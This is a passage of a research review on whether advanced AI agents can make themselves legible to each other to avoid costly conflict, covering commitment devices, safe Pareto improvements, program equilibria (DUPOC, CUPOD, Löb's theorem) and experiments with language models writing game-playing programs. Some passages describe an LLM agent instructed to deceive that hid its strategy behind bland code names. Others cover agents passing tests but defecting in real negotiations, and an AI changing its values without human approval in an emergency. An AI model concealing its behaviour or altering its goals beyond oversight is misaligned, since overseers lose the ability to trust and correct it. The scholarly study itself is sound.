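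Dai's answer to the problem of tangled goals faces the same difficulty. Under his 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, he wrote that agents need only isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals. Those parts would have to be modules of the kind that Leskelä doubts. Even if an agent could hand them over, the counterpart would need evidence that they determine what the agent does. A network that scores outcomes sensibly in every test might have little influence on the agent's behaviour when the stakes are high.

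A more optimistic argument comes from research on predictive models. Many different models may predict outcomes from the same data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, some are probably simple enough to understand. Leskelä thinks the argument may extend poorly to general intelligence, especially when agents compete and computing power is limited. She adds that understanding how an agent makes decisions may not be enough to verify what it will do in a particular negotiation, particularly if the agent is more capable than its reader and has reason to mislead the reader.

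### Trust without legibility

Opaque agents would still want to make deals, so Leskelä looks for other ways to make their promises credible. Ideally, a method would work for many kinds of agreement, would not depend on how the agents are built, and would not use up the gains from the deals. None of the methods she considers clearly meets all three conditions.

A jointly built arbitrator would not have to punish anyone, which might make it acceptable to agents that could never agree on a set of laws. But if minds are as hard to read as the worm example suggests, the arbitrator may have to be enormously more capable than the agents it judges. Leskelä expects it would still rely partly on indirect evidence, such as an agent's origins and small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

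Once the agents have made their most valuable deals, the remaining ones may not justify running the arbitrator. Leskelä thinks this might not matter, since a world with few gains left would already be fairly cooperative. She may be right if the old deals hold by themselves, but if the agents kept them only because the arbitrator was watching, they could not safely stop running it. One reader asked whether such an arbitrator would amount to a singleton, a single power above all the others.

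A network of partial trust might require fewer resources. In Leskelä's example, agents A and B can trust each other because they share many modules, and B and C can trust each other because they share a history. A and C are strangers with very different designs, but they can verify an agreement through B. Larger networks could have longer chains, and agents could sell each other their services as evaluators.

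Leskelä mentions the Myerson value, a formula from game theory for dividing joint gains that gives more to players who connect others. Suppose a deal between A and C is worth 90. If they can deal directly, the formula gives each of them 45 and B nothing. If they can deal only through B, each of the three gets 30. This gives B a good reason to help, but if B is paid only when the deal goes ahead, it also has a reason to vouch for agents it should not trust. Long chains are also less reliable. If each link is reliable 90% of the time and the links fail independently, a chain of five holds only 59% of the time. Leskelä calls the step from this sketch to a practical scheme shaky, because which agents can trust each other depends mostly on how they happened to come about.

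Her simplest alternative is an automatic device that a counterpart can understand without understanding the agent behind it. The Soviet Union presumably built nuclear control systems that could retaliate on sensor data alone, with very little human involvement, but it told outsiders little about them, which made them less useful as a deterrent. Companies do something similar when they make an irreversible investment that commits them to one strategy.

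Such devices respond badly to events their designers did not foresee. For example, unusual weather has contributed to nuclear weapons nearly being launched by mistake. The devices are also too crude to express most of the contracts agents would want to make. Even a device that works perfectly may not bind a clever agent, which can arrange the surroundings beforehand so that it can still break the deal.

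Software can make these devices more flexible. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, by Sun, Crapis and colleagues, describes cryptographic systems that no single party controls. People already use them to coordinate algorithms that face hostile opponents with real money at stake. One of Leskelä's readers proposed that an agent could use a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter, to commit to acting through a particular neural network. The counterpart would then know which network it was dealing with but would still have to work out what that network will do.

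Automatic devices are better suited to threats than to trade. Leskelä thinks methods that require work from both sides are better suited to trade, because the target of a threat has little reason to help prove that the threat is real. A kidnapper, for example, could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. If the first advanced agents can use only automatic devices, they may learn to make credible threats before credible promises.

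She also considers sending a delegate with different incentives. A manager whose job is to keep a company in the market, whatever the effect on profits, will fight a new competitor even where the owners might give way. But the competitor has to believe the manager really has these incentives, and an AI delegate as complex as its owner is just as opaque. The owner could train a delegate for a single negotiation and let the counterpart watch the training. But carrying out the resulting deal would probably still require a more general agent, which the counterpart would also have to trust.

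Reputation takes less effort than any of these, but Leskelä considers it unreliable when the stakes keep rising. An agent that plans to cheat once the prize is large enough has good reason to be honest until then. A reader replied that if honesty in small matters is such weak evidence of trustworthiness, fewer dishonest agents will bother with it, which will make it stronger evidence. The reader also thought that agents could use their early dealings to steer towards a future of many small decisions rather than a few huge ones, which would keep reputation valuable for longer.

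### Legibility that comes late

Besides better trade, Leskelä sees another reason for agents to rebuild themselves eventually, which is that a design based on compact principles of intelligence could be more efficient as well as easier to read. A reply to *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* adds that an agent with an explicit, stable statement of its values is harder to manipulate and less likely to drift away from them. Agents might therefore want clear goals for their own protection, even if no one else wanted to read them.

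Leskelä qualifies this concession. Agents could implement the same compact principles in many ways, some of which may be hard to read. An agent might also start a process elsewhere before it rebuilds itself, and a counterpart that inspected only the new design would miss it. Even if the rebuilding works, the earlier, opaque agents may already have settled some disputes that their more legible successors cannot reopen.

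## The view that strategic pressure, more than engineering, will keep agents opaque

Leskelä doubts that advanced agents could read one another. In the sequence *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) reach a similar worry by a different argument. In the post that defines costly conflict, Clifton imagines agents that cannot read each other but can modify themselves, or design successors, so that others can inspect them. Clifton asks why such agents might still fight when they could make themselves legible.

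### What legibility could prevent

Clifton sorts the causes of costly conflict between rational agents, meaning agents that choose whatever gives them the best result on average, given their beliefs. Clifton takes two causes from Fearon, private information and the inability to commit, and adds miscoordination, where agents fail to coordinate on a peaceful settlement that is available to them. Fearon's theory rules this out because he assumed that agents would find an efficient equilibrium whenever one existed. Agents may also have what Clifton calls conflict-prone preferences, such as spite, which make them less averse to conflict. Clifton claims that these causes cover all but a few implausible cases.

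Legibility could prevent fights caused by private information, as it did in the dispute over a prize of 100 when A could read B. It could also help a rising power commit to not growing much stronger, or to compensating its neighbour for its weaker position. A successor built to carry out a treaty could make either promise credible.

Clifton argues that the list is complete using a result by Kalai and colleagues (2010), which resembles the one Benja and cousin_it worked out in the comments on Dai's post. The Kalai result implies that agents with no peaceful equilibrium must lack information, the power to commit or a way to draw lots.

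Agents can still fail to reach an available equilibrium. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

Fearon's dispute over $100, in which each side can expect $30 from a fight, shows why an agent might run this risk. Suppose each agent can either lock in a demand for $60 or wait. An agent that waits gets $40 if the other locks in and $50 if the other also waits. An agent that locks in gets $60 if the other waits, but only $30 if both lock in and fight. Locking in is better on average if an agent thinks the other is less than 50% likely to do the same. If both agents think so, they will both lock in and fight, even though neither was wrong about the other's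 strength or costs.

Legibility would prevent this fight if each agent looked at the other's demand before committing to its own. But *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that an agent that waits to learn the other's demand gives up its chance to influence it. In the example, an agent that looks first and finds a demand for $60 can do no better than accept $40. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they look, no matter how well they can read each other.

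Agents could all resolve to demand a fair split and refuse anything worse. The same essay objects that this works only if nearly every agent powerful enough to matter does it. Very capable agents might converge on the best way to solve a problem in the natural world, but the best way to bargain depends on who the other bargainers are. Agents that have dealt with different opponents may settle on different methods, and therefore on different ideas of what is fair.

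Legibility would not cure a taste for conflict either. Suppose that in the $100 dispute each side counts every dollar the other loses as worth s dollars to itself. The splits that both prefer to fighting then give A an amount between

50 − 20(1 − s)/(1 + s) and 50 + 20(1 − s)/(1 + s).

Without spite, the splits that both sides would accept instead of war range from $30 to $70. When s is one half, the range shrinks to roughly $43 to $57, and when s is 1, only an even split is left, which neither side prefers to war. A narrower range also leaves less room for mistakes about strength, so spite makes the other causes of conflict more dangerous. An agent that could read its counterpart's spite would know about the problem, but knowing would not widen the range.

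Clifton thinks training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers keep the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by lowering an opponent's score instead of raising its own. Some agents might also be unforgiving, meaning they would rather punish a counterpart indefinitely than accept any settlement except their favourite. Two unforgiving agents with different favourites would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither had chosen to.

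### Why agents that could become legible might not

A legible successor can prevent a fight only if the agents build it in time. Clifton's main reason to doubt that they will is that designing one may be difficult and slow. An agent that puts effort into the design has less left for keeping up with a rival, which may get far ahead in the meantime.

Clifton gives no figures, but the dispute over a prize of 100 can supply some. When A could not read B, fights wasted 10 on average. Suppose A has a dispute like this in every period, that rebuilding would save it half the waste, or 5 a period, and that its weaker position costs it 15 a period while it rebuilds. If the work takes T periods, and δ is again the value today of a unit that arrives next period, rebuilding pays only when

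5δᵀ > 15(1 − δᵀ).

With δ at 0.9, A should rebuild if the work takes two periods, but not if it takes three. This assumes that A survives the rebuilding. If B could turn a temporary lead into a permanent victory, A would never collect the savings, and even one period might be too long.

A and B could avoid this by rebuilding at the same time, so that neither falls behind. But each would have to trust the other not to keep arming in secret, and while both are opaque, neither can check by reading the other. They would therefore already need some legibility to rebuild safely. The gradual disarmament that Conitzer and Oesterheld propose might reduce the danger if the rebuilding can be divided into small steps that each side can verify. Otherwise the agents face a commitment problem like those in Fearon's theory, even though both have the engineering skill to solve it.

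Early systems may also lack that skill. Clifton suggests that AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can design complete successors, examine a rival's inner workings or foresee the disputes their own reasoning will lead them into. If abilities arrive in this order, early AGIs may be little better than humans at proving what they know and keeping their promises. The order is plausible because an agent can start a conflict by damaging something its rival depends on, but to design a successor it must understand its own goals well enough to pass them on. Nobody has shown, however, that the gap between the two will be long.

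Some barriers to transparency might remain even for agents with plenty of time and skill. Clifton considers complex AGI civilisations in the far future, whose willingness to fight might depend on too many things to describe briefly. One civilisation might have to run computationally intensive simulations of another in many hypothetical situations to find out how it would respond to a threat. It might also be unable to verify that the information it received is what the other side acts on.

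This is closer to Leskelä's doubts than to a point about strategy, and how much it matters depends on how precisely the parties need to read each other. In the $100 dispute without spite, each side does better with any share above $30 than with a fight. A counterpart that misjudged this figure by $10 could still offer $45 and get a deal. Precision matters more when one side tries to take nearly everything, or when spite has narrowed the range of deals both sides would accept.

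### Faithful agents with the wrong design

The delay in rebuilding and the lack of skill matter most while several AI systems are becoming powerful at about the same time, which Clifton calls a multipolar takeoff. During such a period, one system can quickly overtake another, and agents may face very high-stakes decisions before they are good at bargaining. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* adds that an agent can gain enough power to do a lot of damage without being an excellent bargainer. As Leskelä also warned, later agents may be unable to reopen what earlier ones settled.

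Clifton and colleagues argue that intent-aligned AIs, which try to do what their overseers want, could still get into conflicts that none of their overseers would endorse after reflection. Most overseers don't want a ruinous war, and an AI that was unsure could ask them. Such a conflict would therefore happen only if an AI lacked some ability it needed for cooperation, or misunderstood how its overseers wanted it to deal with others, and if asking them also failed to prevent the conflict.

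In one scenario, designers lock in an architecture that cannot solve problems of information and commitment. Suppose two companies each put an opaque agent in charge of their operations because it performs slightly better than a legible one, at a time when they have no quarrel. Years later, the agents dispute something valuable. Both companies want a peaceful deal and their agents are trying to get one, but neither agent can show what it would accept or prove that it will keep its word. Consulting the companies does not help, because the agents are already pursuing what the companies want. Either company could order a legible replacement, but the other could take advantage of the time needed to build it.

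Each company made a choice that was reasonable when nothing was at stake, assuming it could add legibility whenever it was needed.

DiGiovanni now studies a related way that agents could lock out peaceful options. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. For example, two agents could make the same demands they would have made anyway, but agree that if the talks fail, they will simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. An agent could also give its successor a surrogate goal, which is a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one, so that anyone who threatens the successor will threaten the new goal instead of the original.

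Suppose developers strictly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. DiGiovanni notes that if a war between AIs killed all the humans, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The rule could also prevent it from building a successor with a treaty written into its goals. DiGiovanni proposes letting an AI adopt a surrogate goal when it cannot reach any human, and thinks this exception would add very little risk. Developers would still have to make sure that an AI could not use the exception to change its values for other reasons.

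DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone intervening, but worries that an early mistake could prevent this in some cases. Agents may also have reasons to decline. A 2026 post from the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses obstacles including the risk that taking part might encourage the other side to demand more, and the possibility that the parties might disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use.

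Clifton and colleagues agree that many of these problems can be left to faithful AI assistants if such assistants will soon do research much faster than people can. They recommend that people work on the problems that can't wait, because an assistant that arrives after an irreversible commitment can't do much about it. They suggest writing a manual for the overseers of early systems on how to avoid such commitments.

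### Evidence that would count against the view

The strongest evidence against this view would be that an opaque agent can be replaced quickly and cheaply with one that others can inspect. Researchers could measure how long the replacement takes and how much a rival of similar ability gains in the meantime. If the replacement took days and a rival needed months to gain a dangerous lead, agents would have little reason to delay. They would also have little reason to delay if outsiders could reliably verify that both sides had paused, even if rebuilding stayed slow.

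Observers will also be able to see which abilities AI systems gain first. If AI systems were regularly designing successors that outsiders could inspect, while still unable to do each other serious harm, Clifton's concern about the skills of early systems would be much weaker. To test the claim about complexity, researchers could write a short summary of an agent's willingness to fight and use it to predict the agent's behavior in simulated disputes that they hadn't used to write the summary. Accurate predictions would count against the claim, though only for agents as complex as the ones tested, and only if those agents behave the same way when the stakes are real.

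Agents could pass all these tests perfectly and still go to war because their demands are incompatible. Assessing that risk requires evidence about how agents bargain, including whether independently trained systems arrive at the same idea of a fair split and whether they consider alternatives before they commit. DiGiovanni plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, but is unsure how well the results will generalize to future systems. In DiGiovanni's informal experience, current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

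A long peace between opaque agents would be weak evidence either way. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* predicts that smart agents will avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and disputes only the arguments that this is almost certain. Stronger evidence would be a serious dispute in which two opaque agents stopped to rebuild themselves and neither exploited the pause.

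## Whether agents that can read each other cooperate

People who expect agents to make themselves legible assume that agents would cooperate better if they could read each other. Researchers have examined that assumption mainly through program games. These games are artificial, but the agents in them are completely legible to each other, so researchers can often prove what follows from that.

### Choosing a program instead of a move

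Take an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and let two designers each submit a program to play it. Each program receives the text of the other and then makes its move, and the designers collect the payoffs. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither designer could do better by submitting a different one while the other's program stays the same. If π₁(π₂) is the move that program π₁ makes after reading π₂, and u₁ is player 1's payoff, this requires

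u₁(π₁(π₂), π₂(π₁)) ≥ u₁(ρ(π₂), π₂(ρ))

for every program ρ that player 1 could submit instead, and likewise for player 2. In an ordinary game, a player who switches moves does not affect the other player's move. Here ρ appears twice on the right-hand side, because the other program reads ρ and may respond to it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, use these payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with A's payoff first:

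| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium. If B's program defects whatever it reads, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so A cannot gain by switching to a program that cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any equilibrium of the ordinary game in which the players do not randomise is also an equilibrium of the program game, however much the programs learn about each other. Legibility can therefore add better outcomes without ruling out mutual defection.

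Tennenholtz showed how programs that can read each other can reach a cooperative equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. His program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both designers submit it, each gets a payoff of 3. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects and the designer who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

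A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself works only if the designers have agreed on the exact text beforehand. Two companies that independently wrote the same rule would almost certainly choose different variable names, and their programs would defect against each other. If companies did agree on a text and one later corrected a spelling mistake in a comment, cooperation would stop. The program also doesn't analyze how a different program would behave, so it defects against one that always cooperates just as it does against one that always defects.

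### Programs that search for proofs

A more robust program would work out what the other program will do, however that program is written. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies one called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC searches all proofs of up to k characters for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

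As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, so no opponent can get more than 3. If two DUPOCs cooperate, they are therefore in equilibrium.

It is not obvious that two DUPOCs cooperate with each other. The first needs a proof that the second will cooperate, but the second cooperates only if it finds a proof that the first will, and so on without end. No proof of limited length could contain the whole chain. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and both programs would defect.

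For large enough k, both cooperate. The reason is a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of p, then p is true", it can prove p. Let p be the claim that both DUPOCs cooperate. A short enough proof of p would make p true, since both programs would find it and cooperate. Leaving aside the limit on length, the proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's result it can also prove p, and both programs cooperate.

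1. Construct a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with the meaning of Ψ gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, each program finds it, and they do cooperate.
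4. Steps 2 and 3 establish that if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is what Ψ means, so this reasoning is itself a proof of Ψ.
5. Ψ therefore has a proof, and by step 4 both programs cooperate.

A single sentence that refers to itself replaces the endless chain. For real programs, the proof also has to fit within k characters. Critch had already proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It works because writing down the number k takes only about log k characters, so the necessary proof grows much more slowly than the space available for it. The theorem guarantees that some k is large enough but doesn't give its value.

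Critch's proof assumed that the formal system can check its own proofs efficiently. Duclaux and colleagues used one particular system, the standard axioms of arithmetic plus two symbols for the moves, and proved a weaker efficiency result that is still enough for the argument. They wrote the whole argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, so errors in the mathematics are very unlikely.

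It is much less certain that this works in practice. The time needed to search all possible proofs in order grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the known proof first, they finish almost at once. But this requires the designers to have expected this kind of opponent, and Critch and colleagues left open whether two DUPOCs with somewhat different code could manage it on an ordinary computer. Duclaux and colleagues consider the full search impractical and prove how their programs would behave instead of running them.

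Two DUPOCs can cooperate even if their source code differs or is written in different programming languages. Their moves can also be probabilistic. If each program cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other cooperates with at least that probability, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%.

Critch and colleagues imagine two human institutions using the same logic. Each inspects the other's policies and staff, and both sign a statement that, based on these inspections, they are going to cooperate. The statement comes true because each institution already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will. It is not a contract and adds no means of enforcement.

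DUPOC also gives its opponents a reason to be legible. An opponent that cooperates in a way DUPOC can verify gets 3. If the opponent's code is too tangled for DUPOC to analyse, DUPOC defects, and the opponent gets 0 for cooperating or 1 for defecting. Where such programs are common, unreadable cooperation is the worst policy. This supports Dai's argument that competition favours agents able to verify each other, though only if something like DUPOC is practical and common enough to matter. Critch and colleagues' open problems include finding when a population that contains DUPOCs will evolve to reward legible cooperation throughout.

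### Friendly rules that lead to defection

A designer might find DUPOC too quick to defect and prefer CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which searches for a proof that the other program will defect and cooperates if it finds none. CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates, so it looks like the more promising partner.

Yet two CUPODs with large k defect against each other. Löb's theorem applies as before, but p is now the claim that both defect. A proof of p would make both defect, so by the theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

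Whether two CUPODs cooperate depends on k, the limit on proof length. With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no useful proof is that short. Two CUPODs with that limit would cooperate with each other for the same reason, but they eventually switch to defecting as the limit rises and they get better at reading each other. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions that get along mainly because they do not understand each other very well should consider changing from a rule like CUPOD's to one like DUPOC's before they open themselves to inspection.

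The outcome when DUPOC meets CUPOD was an open problem in 2022. Duclaux and colleagues have since settled it for their proof system, which treats the two moves as interchangeable labels. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof therefore produces another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two programs must make opposite moves against each other. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. With the payoffs above, DUPOC gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0.

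Other designs are just as hard to predict. One program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's. For large k, two such programs cooperate with each other and with DUPOC, even though the two might seem likely to wait for each other forever.

Another program, meant to avoid exploitation, defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues thought it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large k, it defects against every opponent. In logic, "if I cooperate, you defect" counts as true whenever I don't cooperate. If the program finds a proof of that statement, it defects, which makes the statement true whatever the opponent does. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Three specialists misjudged a program a few lines long, so the designers of more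 complicated agents may well be wrong about how their agents will treat each other.

Even complete access to an opponent's code does not always let an agent verify that the opponent will cooperate. Suppose a program defects if it finds a proof that its opponent is one particular program, and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC this search fails, so the program always cooperates. To verify that, DUPOC has to prove, in at most k characters, that a search through all proofs of up to k characters fails. Whether a proof that short exists depends on an unsolved problem about the length of consistency proofs. Duclaux and colleagues report their main results on the assumption that it does not exist, then repeat the analysis on the opposite assumption. If it does not exist, DUPOC defects against this program, even though the program's code is completely open and it always cooperates with DUPOC.

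### Whether a population finds cooperation

Since mutual defection remains an equilibrium, it matters which equilibrium agents reach. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with eight programs. Two each play a fixed move, four simulate the opponent against other programs, and two are DUPOC and CUPOD. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

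One study found three groups of equilibria when every program is fully readable. In the first, both players always cooperate, and in the second, both always defect. In the third, the players choose programs at random, and both cooperate with probability 11/18.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9. DUPOC protects programs more generous than itself by lowering the average payoff from defecting. Against a mixture of one third DUPOC and two thirds programs that always cooperate, a defector gets 3 from the cooperators and 0 from DUPOC. Its average is 2, which is no more than it would get by cooperating. With any less DUPOC in the mixture, it would get more by defecting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where defection is more tempting, DUPOC would have to make up half of the mixture.

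To see which equilibrium evolution would select, Duclaux and colleagues simulated large populations using replicator dynamics, a model in which a program's share grows when it earns more than the average. All 1,000 randomly drawn starting mixtures ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in all of them, usually alongside the program that always cooperates and another that copies how its opponent treats an unconditional cooperator.

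The result holds up fairly well when the set-up changes. With two additional programs that cooperate with everyone except one named target, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation. With the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about failed searches, 95.9% did, and the rest were still defecting at the end of an extremely long simulation.

A simple case shows how a population can get stuck. Suppose a share x of a population is DUPOC, the rest always defect, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defectors always get 1. DUPOC gets 1 from a defector and 3 from another DUPOC, an average of 1 + 2x. Under replicator dynamics its share grows at the rate

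2x²(1 − x).

DUPOC's share of the population never shrinks, but it barely grows while DUPOC is rare, because DUPOC hardly ever meets another copy of itself. Halving its starting share roughly doubles the time it takes to become common. In the simulations, each of the eight programs began with an eighth of the population on average, so the results are good evidence that conditional cooperation spreads once it is reasonably common, but not that it would appear in the first place.

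Conitzer and Oesterheld noted that standard learning algorithms tend to settle on mutual defection even in program games. This may be partly because an agent that starts to cooperate conditionally gains nothing until its partner does something similar, so trial and error does little to reinforce conditional cooperation at the start.

Learning agents can do better if they account for how their opponent learns. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), Hutter found that when such agents could see each other's decision-making, they reliably learned to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They had more trouble in the game of chicken, where each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. The dispute over $100 in which each agent can lock in a demand for $60 has the same structure.

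### Seeing only part of the other program

In practice, an agent will often know much less about its counterpart than the full code. Oesterheld and colleagues studied one such case in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023). Each program sees only a single number that measures how similar the two programs are, and uses it to set its chance of cooperating. Cooperating with similar programs can be stable if a designer who switches a program to defection also makes it measurably less similar to the other program.

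That condition fails when a player can always replace its program with one that makes a different move but looks the same to the other side. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can do this, the pure equilibria of the program game lead only to the outcomes of the ordinary game's pure equilibria, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Knowing an agent's size or manufacturer will not help if an agent that would defect could have the same size and manufacturer. Test questions will not help either if the agent can distinguish them from real negotiations, since it can answer them well and still defect in a real negotiation.

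Their experiments gave each of the eight programs only probabilities for its possible opponents, not the actual opponent's code. Each program determines which of these opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them, then adds up their probabilities. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold α (0.8, for example), called caution.

The beliefs give most weight to programs that resemble the actual opponent. Resemblance is measured in two ways. One counts how many of the eight possible opponents two programs treat differently. The other counts the edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's. In both cases, a temperature setting controls how sharply the belief concentrates on the closest programs.

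The authors measured transparency by how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity is removed by a clue drawn from the belief. If B is the opponent, initially equally likely to be any of N programs, and S is the clue, then

t = 1 − H(B|S) / log₂N,

where H(B|S) is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. With eight programs there are 3 bits to begin with, so t = 0.48 means that the clue removes 1.44 of them on average. The authors raised t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and found the lowest value at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

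| Caution α | Lowest t, beliefs based on behaviour | Lowest t, beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When α is 0.8 and beliefs are based on behaviour, cooperation appears abruptly as transparency (t) rises. At t = 0.47, every equilibrium is mutual defection. At t = 0.48, full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population reaches it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no simulated population ends there above the threshold.

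Below the threshold, populations nearly always settle on mutual defection. The exceptions are a few narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural beliefs, where populations cycle endlessly among several programs and both sides cooperate only about 20% of the time. Under the opposite assumption about failed searches, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps between them. The existence of a single threshold is therefore less certain than the overall link between transparency and cooperation.

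These results suggest that agents may not have to read each other perfectly to cooperate, if they are willing to act without being certain. But the thresholds may depend more on how the programs use their beliefs than on how much information cooperation requires. Every program is closest to itself, so the real opponent is always the most probable candidate. A program that acted on that candidate alone would respond as if it could read its opponent perfectly at any t above zero. Evidence about real agents, however, will sometimes point to the wrong candidate, and the true one may not be among those considered.

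### Language models that write programs

A proof that suitable programs exist does not mean that anyone will write them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can understand strategic programs and whether they write cooperative ones.

The test of understanding used 239 strategies from a public library for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read a strategy's code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The strategy was then run to check the prediction. To keep models from relying on helpful labels, one version removed the comments and replaced the strategy names, and a harder version also scrambled function and variable names.

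The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time with the strategies' names masked and 84.2% of the time with the code scrambled. Several weaker models improved greatly when told to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. Models made more mistakes on strategies that use random numbers. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

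Whether 88% is enough depends on the payoffs. Suppose A cooperates when it predicts that B will cooperate and defects otherwise, and its predictions are right with probability r. If B cooperates, it gets 3 when A is right and 0 when A is wrong, an average of 3r. If B defects, it gets 1 when A is right and 5 when A is wrong, an average of 5 − 4r. Cooperating is better for B when r is above 5/7, or about 71%.

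By that calculation, even the score on scrambled code would be high enough to make cooperation worthwhile. But people wrote the library's strategies to play the game, not to fool a reader. An opponent that knew which programs A misjudges could submit one of them, and A's average accuracy would then do little to protect it.

In the main experiment, two copies of the language model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. There were ten runs of ten stages each. At each stage a model described its strategy in words and then turned it into a program, which played ten rounds of the game. The model could study its opponent's program from the previous stage before writing, and the new program could read the opponent's current code while playing.

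The models played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Each model received one of three instructions. Cooperative agents were told to maximise their score without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. Selfish agents were told only to maximise their score, and deceptive agents could also mislead their opponent, including through how they presented their code.

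Cooperative, selfish and deceptive agents all generally did best against cooperative agents. Selfish and deceptive agents exploited cooperative ones only moderately, and deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. This is mildly encouraging for anyone designing agents to cooperate openly.

A readable program can still obscure its strategy. In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply, while making its code look like a simple rule for chasing nearby coins. Its written plan included a decoy function and a misleading comment. The finished program contained neither, but it did hide the prediction behind bland names. The displayed code was the code that played, so a careful reader could have worked out what it did, though a hurried reader might not have.

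The paper then uses the average scores to simulate how the three types would fare in a changing population. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents, depending on the starting mixture. The paper suggests that cooperation does better in the Prisoner's Dilemma because good cooperative strategies for it are simple to write, whereas the Coin Game also requires reasoning about positions and movement.

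Reading the opponent's code may have had little to do with these outcomes. The programs examined it most in the first stage and much less afterwards, relying increasingly on the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even when the players cannot read each other at all. Isolating the effect of legibility would have required a comparison with games in which neither the models nor their programs could see the opponent's code.

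A smaller experiment bears more directly on code reading. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, was told to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, and the two writers could not coordinate. Over ten runs of 20 rounds each, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After both cooperated in a round, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. The programs avoided the brittleness of Tennenholtz's exact-copy rule, but the model had been told to base cooperation on similarity, with tit for tat as a suggested fallback.

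### From programs to agents

The rules of the game in these studies guarantee that the program an agent discloses is the one that will act. A counterpart in a real negotiation has no such guarantee, and an agent might disclose a false or incomplete program. The proofs about DUPOC and the experiments with language models describe what agents could do after solving that problem.

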